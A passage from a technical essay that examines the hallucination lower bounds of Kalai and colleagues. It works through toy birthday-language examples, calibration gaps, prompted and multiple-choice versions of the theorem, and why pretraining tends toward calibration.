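| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0 |

All four models yield the same classifier, which accepts the 800 sentences, rejects everything else and has an IIV error rate of 0.1. Yet the models' generation error rates range from zero to 30 percent, so we can't tell how often a model errs from its IIV error rate without also knowing something about $\delta$. The last three rows show that each percentage point of excess above the threshold can lower the generation error rate by a full percentage point, so the theorem couldn't subtract less than $\delta$ for such models.

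The model in the last row never errs because it only repeats the 800 sentences it has learned. The theorem still holds for it, but the calibration gap $\delta$ cancels its miss rate, so the lower bound on its error rate is slightly below zero. The two also cancel for a model that always outputs "I don't know". In the toy language of sixteen texts, where "I don't know" is one of four equally common valid texts, this model misses the other three, so its miss rate is 3/4. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 instead of 1/4, so $\delta$ is also 3/4. Vempala's objection that the theorem can't be true applies only to the informal version without $\delta$.

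The inequality also implies that if a model's classifier has an IIV error rate of 0.1 in the birthday language, the model can avoid all generation errors only by giving the texts above the threshold, which are the sentences it has learned, at least 0.197 more probability than the training distribution does. Pretraining works against this, because minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to make this difference in probability, $\delta$, small.

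### Is the argument circular?

The theorem bounds a model's generation errors using a classifier built from the same model's probabilities. If the model gives false sentences too much probability, the classifier will naturally accept some of them. One could therefore object that it is circular to say the model hallucinates because it can't classify, since both kinds of error come from the same probabilities.

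The objection is right about the theorem alone, which relates two properties of one model and doesn't show whether either could have been better. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, similarly describe it as a lower bound in terms of the error rate of an "induced classifier".

Suppose two developers each train a model on sentences about the 1,000 people. The first developer's training text doesn't contain the birthdays of 200 of them. The second developer's text contains all 1,000 birthdays, but training stops too early for the model to learn 200 of them. If the two models end up with the same probabilities, the theorem gives both the same lower bound of 19.7 percent, even though the second developer could remove the errors by training for longer. The first developer couldn't remove them unless its model were no longer calibrated.

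A separate argument about classification distinguishes them. If every date is equally likely to be the right one, all methods of labelling the first developer's sentences about the 200 people have the same expected error rate, because misses and false alarms trade off exactly. Any classifier derived from this training text therefore has an expected IIV error rate of at least 0.1. This argument doesn't depend on the classifier coming from a language model, so it also applies to one trained on labelled examples about the other 800 people.

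If a training method produced calibrated models with an average error rate of 5 percent from this text, then by the theorem it would also produce classifiers with an average IIV error rate of about 2.6 percent. No classifier can be expected to get below 10 percent, so no such method exists. The argument isn't circular, because the evidence that the classification problem is hard comes from outside the model.

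Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the IIV error rate for arbitrary facts, but their wording makes it easy to overlook. They write in the *Nature* article that Theorem 1 "immediately implies" that all pretrained models will err on unlearnable facts, "where err_iiv is necessarily large". Theorem 1 can't show that the IIV error rate has to be large, so they prove this in a separate lemma in the preprint. The lemma holds with high probability for any training algorithm, and its proof is longer than the main theorem's.

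The same distinction applies to Vempala's summary in the talk, that a model will hallucinate if it can't distinguish valid from invalid text. The theorem covers a model that *doesn't* distinguish them, and showing that a model *can't* requires a floor on its classification error. Haupt's doubt about whether classification is hard concerns these floors, not the theorem. Missing information is only one possible source of a floor. Guo and Li, for example, derive one from limited memory, and it applies even to facts in the training data.

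## Does accurate classification guarantee accurate generation?

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives a lower bound on a model's generation error rate, but no upper bound. It shows that a calibrated model must generate errors if it is a poor classifier, but it doesn't rule out a high error rate when a calibrated model is an excellent one.

Suppose that in the language of 1,000 birthdays, many people believe one particular wrong date for each person. A model gives a probability of 1/2,000 to each of the 1,000 true sentences and each of these 1,000 popular false ones, and zero to everything else. Half of its output is false. Yet all 2,000 sentences have probabilities far above the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier accepts every true sentence and only 1,000 of the 364,000 false ones. Given 2,000 IIV examples, it would mislabel about three.

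The table compares this model with the earlier one that has learned 800 birthdays and knows nothing about the other 200.

| | Model lacking 200 birthdays | Model with 1,000 misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.2 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 0.0027 |
| IIV error rate | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| Calibration gap $\delta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 11.7 bits | 11.0 bits |
| Lower bound from Theorem 1 | 0.197 | 0 |
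| Actual generation error rate | 0.1995 | 0.5 |

The misconception model's IIV error rate is about 70 times lower, but it produces two and a half times as many falsehoods. It also has the lower cross-entropy loss, which is the measure that pretraining uses. The lower bound on its generation error rate is zero because twice its IIV error rate and the correction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ are both 1,000/364,000.

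A stricter definition of calibration wouldn't exclude this model. Its $\delta$ is zero at every threshold, not just at 1/364,000. For any threshold below 1/2,000, the accepted set contains all 2,000 sentences, and both the model and the training distribution give that set a probability of 1. For any higher threshold, the set is empty. The model also passes Kalai and Vempala's test, as Das and Srivastava present it. The test groups texts that the model gives the same probability, then averages the training distribution within each group. A calibrated model matches these averages. Here the true sentences have a probability of 1/1,000 in the training distribution and the misconceptions have zero, so the average is 1/2,000, which is the probability the model gives each sentence. In the talk on the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala says that any such "coarsening" of a distribution is calibrated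 with it.

The example does not require false training text either. Suppose the 1,000 people are 500 pairs of siblings, and a model trained only on true text has learned each pair's two dates but not which sibling has which. It would then give equal probability to one true and one false sentence about each person.

### Why a few favoured falsehoods hardly count

The IIV problem samples all errors equally, regardless of how often the model produces each one. Each misconception makes up 1/364,000 of the erroneous examples but 1/2,000 of the model's output, 182 times as much. The false-alarm rate of 1,000/364,000 therefore corresponds to a generation error rate of one half.

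A ceiling on the generation error rate has to take this ratio into account. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the model's most favoured error divided by the threshold. Then

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{miss rate} + \rho \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

Under the model, the texts below the threshold have a total probability of at most the miss rate plus $\delta$, and each error above the threshold has a probability of at most $\rho/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the classifier makes no mistakes and $\delta$ is zero, the upper bound on the generation error rate is zero, so perfect classification guarantees perfect generation for a calibrated model. Nearly perfect classification doesn't guarantee accurate generation, because $\rho$ can be very large. If there were nine misconceptions per person instead of one, and the model gave all 10,000 sentences equal probability, 90 percent of its output would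 be false, but the IIV error rate would still be only 1.2 percent.

Adding errors that the model never makes also improves the classification score without improving the output. If the sentences gave the hour of birth as well as the date, there would be 8,759,000 false sentences. A model that still split its probability evenly between one true sentence and one misconception per person would have an IIV error rate of about 0.006 percent, but half its output would still be false. Limiting the error set to plausible texts excludes gibberish but still leaves many falsehoods that nobody is likely to say.

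Real models do make some errors more often than others. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled many programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o for one programming-contest problem and grouped them by behaviour. The task was to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that a second string's letters appear in it in order. About 7 percent of the programs were correct, but 23 percent shared the same bug. These programs never moved on to the next letter of the second string, so they reported that no solution existed when there was one. Choosing the most common behaviour would therefore have selected a faulty program.

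Dai and colleagues nevertheless expect a well-trained model to make the correct behaviour more likely than an *arbitrarily chosen* wrong one. Both can be true of the same model, and a test that draws errors uniformly mostly measures the second. But GPT-4o has been post-trained, so it provides only indirect evidence about base models.

### Drawing the errors from plausible mistakes

Drawing the erroneous examples from the mistakes people actually make would give a fairer IIV error rate for a model that can't tell a truth from a misconception, but the theorem would no longer hold. If all the erroneous examples came from the 1,000 misconceptions, the misconception model's classifier would accept every one of them, and its IIV error rate would be 50 percent. The theorem's formula would then put the generation error rate at 0.997 or more, when it is 0.5.

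The argument fails at the text-by-text comparison above the threshold. When errors are drawn uniformly, each accepted error adds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ to the false-alarm rate, and the model must have given that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. When errors are drawn from the misconceptions, each accepted error adds 1/1,000, but the classifier accepts it as soon as the model gives it a probability above 1/364,000. A model that gave each misconception a probability of 1/300,000, and the rest to true sentences, would have the same false-alarm rate of 100 percent, but only one in 300 of its outputs would be false.

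Raising the threshold repairs the proof. Let $q_{\max}$ be the highest probability with which the test draws any single error. If the classifier accepts only texts with a probability above $q_{\max}$, the comparison works again, and the rest of the proof goes through with $\delta$ measured at the new threshold. However, valid texts below a higher threshold can absorb more of the model's probability, so the correction grows:

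$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - |\mathcal{V}|\,q_{\max} - \delta$$

With uniform draws, $q_{\max} = 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and the bound is Theorem 1. With draws only from the misconceptions, $q_{\max}$ is 1/1,000, the correction is 1, and the bound is useless. A mixture of the two can give a better bound, as the misconception model shows. That model's actual generation error rate is 0.5 throughout.

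| Share of test errors drawn from the misconceptions (the rest uniformly) | IIV error rate | Correction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.126 | 0.252 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.249 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for an even mixture, but choosing that mixture requires knowing beforehand how much probability the model gives to misconceptions. The bound also can't show that no better model was achievable. At the raised threshold, the classifier rejects everything and gets half the examples wrong. A classifier that accepted all 2,000 sentences would get only a quarter wrong, even though it couldn't tell truths from misconceptions. The bound would then be twice a quarter minus the correction, which is zero.

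Theorem 4, a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, works better when there are a few tempting wrong answers. In the preprint's proof, Kalai and colleagues pick the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the chance that the classifier accepts an answer equals the probability that the model gives it. A favoured error then counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. If every question has one right and one wrong answer, the IIV error rate averaged over all thresholds equals the generation error rate. For a choice between each true date and its misconception, both rates are 50 percent.

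In that setting, accurate classification across all thresholds guarantees accurate generation. But the equality is nearly a restatement of the model's error rate, because a classifier with a high threshold rejects even a correct answer if the model gives it too little probability.

### Are hallucinations "simply" classification errors?

The preprint's abstract says that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". The next sentence makes the more careful claim that hallucinations will arise through statistical pressure if a model can't distinguish incorrect statements from facts. The theorem supports such a conditional claim for calibrated models when errors far outnumber valid texts. It doesn't show that every hallucination originates in classification errors, and the misconception model is a counterexample to any claim that a low IIV error rate means few hallucinations.

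The misconception model's falsehoods are also classification errors, since the classifier wrongly accepts every one of them. This isn't true of the model that lacks 200 birthdays. Its classifier correctly rejects all the false sentences the model can generate and misclassifies only the 200 true ones. That model's generation error rate is about twice its IIV error rate, in line with the theorem, but the two rates reflect errors on different sentences. The word "originate" is also misleading if it suggests a sequence of events, because a model doesn't run the classifier when it generates text.

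Kalai and colleagues have a reasonable case for a wider reading. Their result is a lower bound, so additional errors don't contradict it. A model can learn popular misconceptions from false statements repeated in its training text, but the theorem assumes that the text contains no such statements. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) say this assumption is meant to show that noise in the data isn't the only cause of hallucination. They call hallucinations copied from mistakes in the data "more predictable and so less interesting".

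The preprint lists copied falsehoods among the causes of error that classification and generation share, but does not treat them formally, on the grounds that the similarity is self-evident. On this reading, "errors in binary classification" refers to a set of familiar causes rather than a measured IIV error rate.

This is a sensible research programme, but its support comes from the individual causes, not from the inequality. Assuming error-free data doesn't remove the difficulty either, as the example of the siblings shows. Vempala says in the talk that "you can trace back the reason" for a hallucination to a reason for misclassification, but the theorem only leads from a classification failure to a generation failure. The abstract of the *Nature* version omits the sentence about binary classification, and the article describes the analysis more modestly as "an organizing lens for a range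 of error phenomena".

No published critique or extension appears to make the point about uniformly drawn errors. *Paper close reading*, a blog post about the preprint's abstract and introduction, questions the same sentence for a different reason. Its author worries that the preprint conflates mistakes by the reward model (a program that scores outputs during post-training), mistakes that depend on what the language model can represent, and mistakes that no classifier could avoid. The theorem doesn't involve reward models, but the inequality indeed doesn't separate the other two kinds. Haupt questions the size of the lower bound, not the lack of an upper bound. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes the framework as saying that a model hallucinates when it can't solve the IIV problem, and extends it to graded validity scores.

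Das and Srivastava come closest to a two-way relation, but they link hallucination to innovation rather than to classification error. If the training data contain no errors, the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate, which is the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training data. For a misconception model trained on all 1,000 true sentences, both rates are 50 percent.

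## What changes when the model answers prompts?

People mostly use language models by giving them a prompt, such as a question, that the response has to address. Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues adds prompts to the reduction, and Theorem 1 is the special case where the prompt is always empty.

### The theorem with prompts

A prompt distribution $\mu$ gives each prompt $c$ a probability $\mu(c)$, and an example is now a pair $(c, r)$ of a prompt and a response. Each prompt has its own valid set $\mathcal{V}_c$ and error set $\mathcal{E}_c$. If the prompt asks for someone's birthday in a fixed format, the valid set contains the correct date and "I don't know", and the error set contains the 364 wrong dates. The training distribution $p(r \mid c)$ and the model $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ now give the probability of each response to a particular prompt. The generation error rate is the average over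 prompts:

$$\text{err} = \sum_{c} \mu(c) \sum_{r \in \mathcal{E}_c} \hat{p}(r \mid c)$$

The model can't influence $\mu$, so it loses one way of avoiding errors. Without prompts, a model makes no mistakes if it only produces sentences about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. If users ask about all 1,000 people equally often, a fifth of the questions concern the other 200, and the model can reliably avoid errors on those only by abstaining.

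IIV examples are still half valid and half erroneous, but each one now begins with a prompt from $\mu$. The response comes either from the training distribution or from a uniform draw among that prompt's errors. The classifier accepts a response when $\hat{p}(r \mid c) > 1/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$, so the prompt with the fewest errors sets the threshold for all prompts. Theorem 2 then states that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

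The calibration gap $\delta$ has the same definition as before, except that the accepted set now consists of prompt-response pairs.

The proof follows that of Theorem 1, with two adjustments. Above the threshold, an accepted error must have a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal{E}_c|$ under the model, so a single threshold must be set using the smallest error set to guarantee this for every prompt. Below the threshold, the valid responses to a prompt have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}_c|$ times the threshold, so the proof uses the largest valid set to cover every prompt. The two set sizes in the resulting fraction, $\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c| / \min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|$, can therefore come from different prompts.

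For fixed-format birthdays, the correction is $2/364 \approx 0.0055$. For the model that has learned 800 of the 1,000 birthdays and guesses the rest, the lower bound is 0.1945 and the actual error rate is 0.1995. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also consider prompts to decrypt a message. With a million possible messages, and abstention again valid, the correction is only 0.000002.

Including abstentions in the training data may reduce errors only slightly, because a calibrated model can learn how often to abstain without learning when. Suppose that 10 percent of the training responses to every birthday question are "I don't know". Such a model would abstain on 10 percent of the questions about the 800 people it knows and 10 percent of the questions about the 200 it doesn't, and its error rate would fall only from 0.1995 to 0.1795. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the conjecture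 that removing errors from the training text and including abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

### A single yes-or-no question

Adding one yes-or-no question to the 1,000 birthday questions makes the lower bound in Theorem 2 useless. The new question has only one wrong answer, so the classifier's threshold rises to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the classifier rejects every response, including the correct answers for the 800 birthdays that the model knows perfectly. Its IIV error rate is 1/2 and $\delta$ is zero, but the correction is 2, which is the number of valid responses to a birthday question (two) divided by the number of wrong answers to the new question (one). The lower bound is therefore −1, although the model gets nearly 20 percent of the questions wrong.

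The theorem can still give a useful bound for a subset of prompts. Let $S$ be a set of prompts with a total probability of $\mu(S)$. Errors on these prompts are part of all errors, so

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \mu(S)\left(2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}^{S} - \frac{\max_{c \in S}|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_{c \in S}|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta_S\right)$$

with the IIV error rate and the calibration gap measured on $S$ alone. If all 1,001 questions are equally likely, leaving out the yes-or-no question gives a bound of 0.1943. If half of all prompts were yes-or-no questions, the bound would be about 0.097, since this argument ignores any errors on them.

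Applying the bound to a subset of prompts requires the model to be calibrated on that subset, which doesn't follow from calibration overall. Suppose half the questions ask for birthdays and half for dates of death, and a model has learned 80 percent of each. It abstains on the birthdays it hasn't learned, although the training distribution never abstains. It gives each date of death it has learned a probability of only 0.75, spreads the rest over the wrong dates, and guesses when it hasn't learned the date. The birthday responses above the threshold have 0.2 too much probability and the death-date responses 0.2 too little, so $\delta$ is zero overall. The overall bound of 0.1945 is correct, since the model's error rate is about 0.2. But all of the errors are about dates of death, and the bound for birthdays alone is slightly below zero.

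Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which offers a theory of why pretraining produces calibration. Their argument needs the model to be well fitted to each set of test questions separately. They assume this, and consider it plausible if the set makes up a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution. This is fair for trivia questions in general, but less so for a narrow category that rarely occurs in the training text.

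Another repair avoids choosing a subset. Nothing in the proof requires a common threshold, so each prompt can have its own, $1/|\mathcal{E}_c|$. The two steps then work prompt by prompt, and the correction becomes an average:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \sum_c \mu(c)\,\frac{|\mathcal{V}_c|}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

The IIV error rate and $\delta$ now refer to the classifier with these thresholds. For the 1,001 questions, the correction is 0.0075 and the bound is about 0.193. The yes-or-no question barely affects the result because it makes up a thousandth of the prompts. This version needs calibration only over all prompts together, but it gives no useful bound if most prompts are yes-or-no questions.

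### Different wordings and long answers

A question may have thousands of valid responses if people can phrase the answer in many ways. This alone doesn't increase the correction, because wrong answers have as many phrasings as right ones. If there are two ways to write every date and two ways to abstain, a birthday question has 4 valid responses and 728 errors, so the ratio of valid responses to errors is still 0.0055.

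But the IIV error rate can change. Suppose 90 percent of writers use the first way of writing a date, and a model has learned this proportion but none of the birthdays. It gives each date a probability of 0.9/365 in the common form and 0.1/365 in the rare one. The threshold is 1/728, so the classifier accepts every date in the common form and rejects every date in the rare form. Its miss rate is 10 percent and its false-alarm rate is 50 percent, which gives a lower bound of about 0.59. With only one way to write each date, the bound would be 0.99, although the model gets 99.7 percent of the birthdays wrong in both cases.

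Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucination when there are several ways to state a fact. They may be right about real models, but Theorem 2 doesn't show it. In this example, the second wording leaves the error rate unchanged and only makes the bound weaker.

Treating all phrasings of an answer as one response restores the stronger bound. The proof only needs a finite set of responses with probabilities, so the responses can be meanings instead of strings. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) groups strings that express the same answer to a question. The model then has to be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Base models were well calibrated in this sense on nearly all the tests, whether they answered in a word or a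 full sentence. This measure isn't the same as $\delta$, but the result suggests that differences in wording needn't prevent calibration.

Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a biography, have far more valid responses than a question about a date, but they also have more erroneous ones. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each either true or false. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is entirely true, so the ratio of valid responses to errors is about one in a million. Twenty separate yes-or-no questions would each have a ratio of 1. A common threshold causes a problem when prompts have very different numbers of responses. If a biography prompt has a million valid responses and a birthday question has 364 errors, the correction for the two together is more than 2,700 (a million divided by 364), even if the ratio for each prompt is tiny. Grouping prompts with similar numbers of responses,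 or giving each prompt its own threshold, avoids this.

The lower bound can be uninformative even when the correction is negligible. Suppose a model always gets ten of the twenty facts right and fills in the other ten at random. It spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 biographies, of which one is correct, so 99.9 percent of its biographies contain an error. All 1,024 are far above the threshold, so the classifier accepts the correct biography and only 1,023 of the 1,048,575 erroneous ones. The lower bound is about 0.1 percent, because most of the erroneous examples in the IIV problem contradict a fact the model always gets right and are therefore easy to reject.

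Judging claims separately is more useful, since the model in this example gets only a quarter of its claims wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also recommends evaluating the calibration of longer responses by factual claims or units of meaning, but warns that sorting answers by meaning and checking claims can introduce errors. However, if each claim is either true or false, judging claims separately turns the biography into twenty yes-or-no questions, and Theorem 2 gives no information about those.

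### Multiple choice

Theorem 4 covers these small sets of answers. It assumes that every prompt has exactly one valid response, so abstention is not an option. Let $C$ be the smallest number of options for any prompt, counting the correct one. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all classifiers that a family of language models can produce, using any setting of the models' parameters and any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The lowest IIV error rate in this set is $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$, and every model in the family satisfies

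$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

The factor is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four and 1.8 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of options grows. There is no correction for set sizes and no calibration gap.

In the proof, Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts a response $r$ to a prompt $c$ with probability $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$.

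The classifier misses the correct answer $a_c$ with probability $1 - \hat{p}(a_c \mid c)$. This equals the model's error rate on prompt $c$, because every other response is an error. The expected miss rate across prompts is therefore err.

To find the false-alarm rate, pick one of the prompt's errors uniformly. The chance that the classifier accepts it is the average probability that the model gives to those errors, which is the prompt's error rate divided by $|\mathcal{E}_c|$. Each prompt has at least $C - 1$ errors, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most $\text{err}/(C-1)$. The IIV error rate is the average of the two rates:

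$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)\text{err} \;=\; \frac{C}{2(C-1)}\,\text{err}$$

At least one threshold has an IIV error rate no higher than the average, and $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is no higher than the rate at that threshold. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Calibration isn't needed because any probability the model doesn't assign to the correct answer goes to errors. This would not hold if abstaining counted as valid, because a model could then avoid all errors without ever answering correctly, by abstaining on every prompt.

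The averaged relation is an inequality only because some prompts may have more than $C$ options. If all prompts have the same number of options, the relation is exact. With four options and a generation error rate of 30 percent, the average miss rate is 30 percent and the average false-alarm rate is 10 percent, so the average IIV error rate is 20 percent.

The theorem can be much weaker than this exact relation because it uses the best classifier rather than the average one. Suppose two models each answer four-option questions with an error rate of 30 percent. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every question and each wrong answer 0.1. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 60 percent of the questions and gives each option 0.25 on the rest.

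| | Model giving every correct answer 0.7 | Model certain of 60% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation error rate | 30% | 30% |
| IIV error rate averaged over thresholds | 20% | 20% |
| IIV error rate at the best threshold | 0% | 20% |
| Lower bound from the best threshold | 0% | 30% |

Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones for the first model. It errs only because it samples its answers, and it would always be right if it chose the most probable one. Choosing the most probable answer doesn't help the second model, because its probabilities contain no information about which answer is right when it hasn't learned the fact. Theorem 4 therefore gives a strong bound only when every model in the family separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, as with old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two.

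For the model that knows ten of the twenty facts in a biography, treating each claim as a two-option question gives an IIV error rate of 25 percent at the best threshold. With a factor of 1, the lower bound is also 25 percent, which equals the share of claims the model gets wrong.

### Do the training data have to look like dialogues?

In Theorem 2, the pretraining data are pairs of prompts and valid responses, and the theorem assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution $\mu$ as those the model later receives. Kalai and colleagues compare such data with those used in distillation, where developers train one model on another's responses. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic, but add that "even higher error rates may be expected" when it fails. Das and Srivastava similarly expect the conclusions of the earlier framework, which had no prompts, to remain valid in more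 realistic settings and perhaps become stronger.

The inequality in Theorem 2 holds for any prompt distribution and any error-free training distribution, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. The assumption does affect the calibration gap $\delta$, which pretraining tends to make small on text like the training text, but not necessarily on other kinds of prompt. If the training prompts and the users' prompts differ by 0.1 in total variation, $\delta$ could be up to 0.2 larger on the users' prompts, enough to cancel the bound of 0.1945 for birthdays. When the assumption fails, errors may well become more common, but the theorem may no longer prove that there are any.

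A mismatch between the training data and users' questions can raise or lower the error rate. If the training data cover 1,000 people equally and the model knows the birthdays of 800, its error rate is 20 percent when users also ask about everyone equally. The rate falls to 5 percent if 95 percent of the questions are about those 800 people, and rises to 50 percent if half are about the other 200. People tend to ask about well-known subjects, which also appear more often in the training text, so it isn't obvious whether this kind of mismatch raises or lowers the error rate in practice.

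The evidence for the claim is better when the *format* differs, for example when a model has read a fact in a document but has to give it in answer to a question. In part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of controlled studies, researchers trained models on synthetic biographies of 100,000 people and on questions and answers about some of them, then tested whether the models could answer questions about the others. According to part 3.2, accuracy was only 9.7 percent when the models read a single version of each biography and then trained on questions. It rose above 85 percent when the researchers mixed the questions into the training from the start. The biographies were the same in both cases, so the format accounted for most of the difference.

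Training on biographies in several wordings, with varying sentence order, also helped, and accuracy reached 96.6 percent even though the questions came afterwards. Ordinary pretraining text also repeats many facts in different words, so a lack of dialogues should hurt accuracy most on facts that appear in only one document.

Some developers convert documents into a format closer to dialogue. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) extracts facts from documents, paraphrases them and uses templates to pair each with an instruction that it validly answers. Continued pretraining on these pairs uses data in the format that Theorem 2 assumes, but the templates don't reproduce how often users ask about each fact.

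## What does calibration mean here, and do language models have it?

The theorem's lower bound on a model's errors is informative only if the calibration gap $\delta$ is small. To explain this gap, Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. To pass a minimal test, the forecaster's average forecast over a year must match the share of days on which it rained. A stricter test makes the same comparison only for days when the forecast was above a fixed level, say 30 percent. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid introduced a much stricter test, which requires rain on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, 40 percent of the days with a 40 percent forecast, and so on.

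A language model in effect makes a forecast for every plausible text, because $\hat{p}(x)$ is its probability that the next text from the training distribution will be $x$. To find $\delta$, we take the texts to which the model gives a probability above the fixed threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and compare their total probability under the model with their share of the training distribution.

A model can pass this test without having learned any facts, just as a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day passes all three weather tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has a $\delta$ of zero if it gives every plausible text the same probability, as the model that has learned none of the 1,000 birthdays does.

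### Estimating the gap from samples

An auditor can estimate $\delta$ without knowing the whole training distribution. The auditor samples training text and model output, computes the model's probability for each text, and compares the share of each sample that is above the threshold. If 8,000 of 10,000 training texts and 9,000 of 10,000 generated texts are above it, the estimate is 0.1, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

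Kalai and colleagues call this estimate trivial, but real models present two difficulties. The first is that the threshold depends on the number of plausible errors, which nobody knows for a real language. The auditor could avoid this problem by comparing the two shares at every possible threshold. If even the largest difference is small, $\delta$ is small regardless of the number of errors.

The second difficulty is memorisation. In the toy language with four valid texts, the model that has memorised three of them gives each a probability of 1/3. Its training examples and its outputs are all above the threshold, so an auditor who reuses the training examples would estimate $\delta$ at zero. The true value is 1/4, because the three texts make up only three quarters of the training distribution. The auditor therefore needs a fresh sample from the same distribution.

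### Expected calibration error and stated confidence

Researchers more often report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group a model's answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences. Kalai and colleagues note that $\delta$ is a weaker measure because it uses a single threshold.

Differences above the threshold can cancel in $\delta$. Suppose 800 true birthday sentences each have a probability of 0.001 in the training distribution, and a model gives half of them a probability of 0.0015 each and the other half 0.0005 each. The total is 0.8 in both distributions, so $\delta$ is zero. The miscalibration measure of Kalai and Vempala, which compares the two distributions group by group, is 0.2. Because the theorem compares only the totals, its lower bound for this model is the same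 as for one that gives each of the 800 sentences the right probability.

Calibration error computed from a model's stated confidence doesn't measure $\delta$, which depends on the probabilities with which the model produces its outputs. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports this kind of error, and in 2025 it was above 70 percent for most models. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't measure hallucination either. If a model always reports 0 percent confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and 100 percent when they are all right. Yet it hallucinates every time in the first case and never in the second.

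### Why pretraining should make the gap small

Pretraining doesn't aim at calibration directly, so a small $\delta$ would have to be a by-product of minimising the cross-entropy loss. The argument that it is one starts from a simple change to the model. Multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor $s$, leave the others alone, and then divide everything by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one again:

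$$\hat{p}_s(x) = \begin{cases} s\,\hat{p}(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{T} \\ \hat{p}(x)/Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = 1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})$$

The factor $s$ lowers the loss by $\log s$ for each training text above the threshold, which is a share $p(\mathcal{T})$ of them, and the division by $Z$ raises it by $\log Z$ for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) - p(\mathcal{T})\log s + \log\left(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\right)$$

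With natural logarithms, the slope of this function at $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, is

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$$

The size of the slope is exactly $\delta$, so unless $\delta$ is zero, a small change in $s$ reduces the loss. The change is a decrease if the model gives the texts above the threshold too much probability, and an increase if it gives them too little. The same calculation works with prompts if each prompt has its own constant $Z$.

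In the talk on the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala concludes that any local optimum of the loss is calibrated in this sense. The written versions add the condition that the class of models must be powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. A model can be at a local optimum for its architecture and still have a large $\delta$ if none of the small changes the architecture allows resembles a change in $s$.

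### When does minimising the loss yield calibration?

The *Nature* article claims that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, citing a more general result from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023). That result is more conditional than the citation suggests. The paper studies programs that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and it rejects the general claim that minimising a suitable loss makes them calibrated.

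The counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half of the cases are "no", with a measurement $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, the true probability of "yes" is one half, but the best-fitting curve rises steadily, so its predictions there are too low on the left and too high on the right. Logistic regression could predict one half for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has a lower loss.

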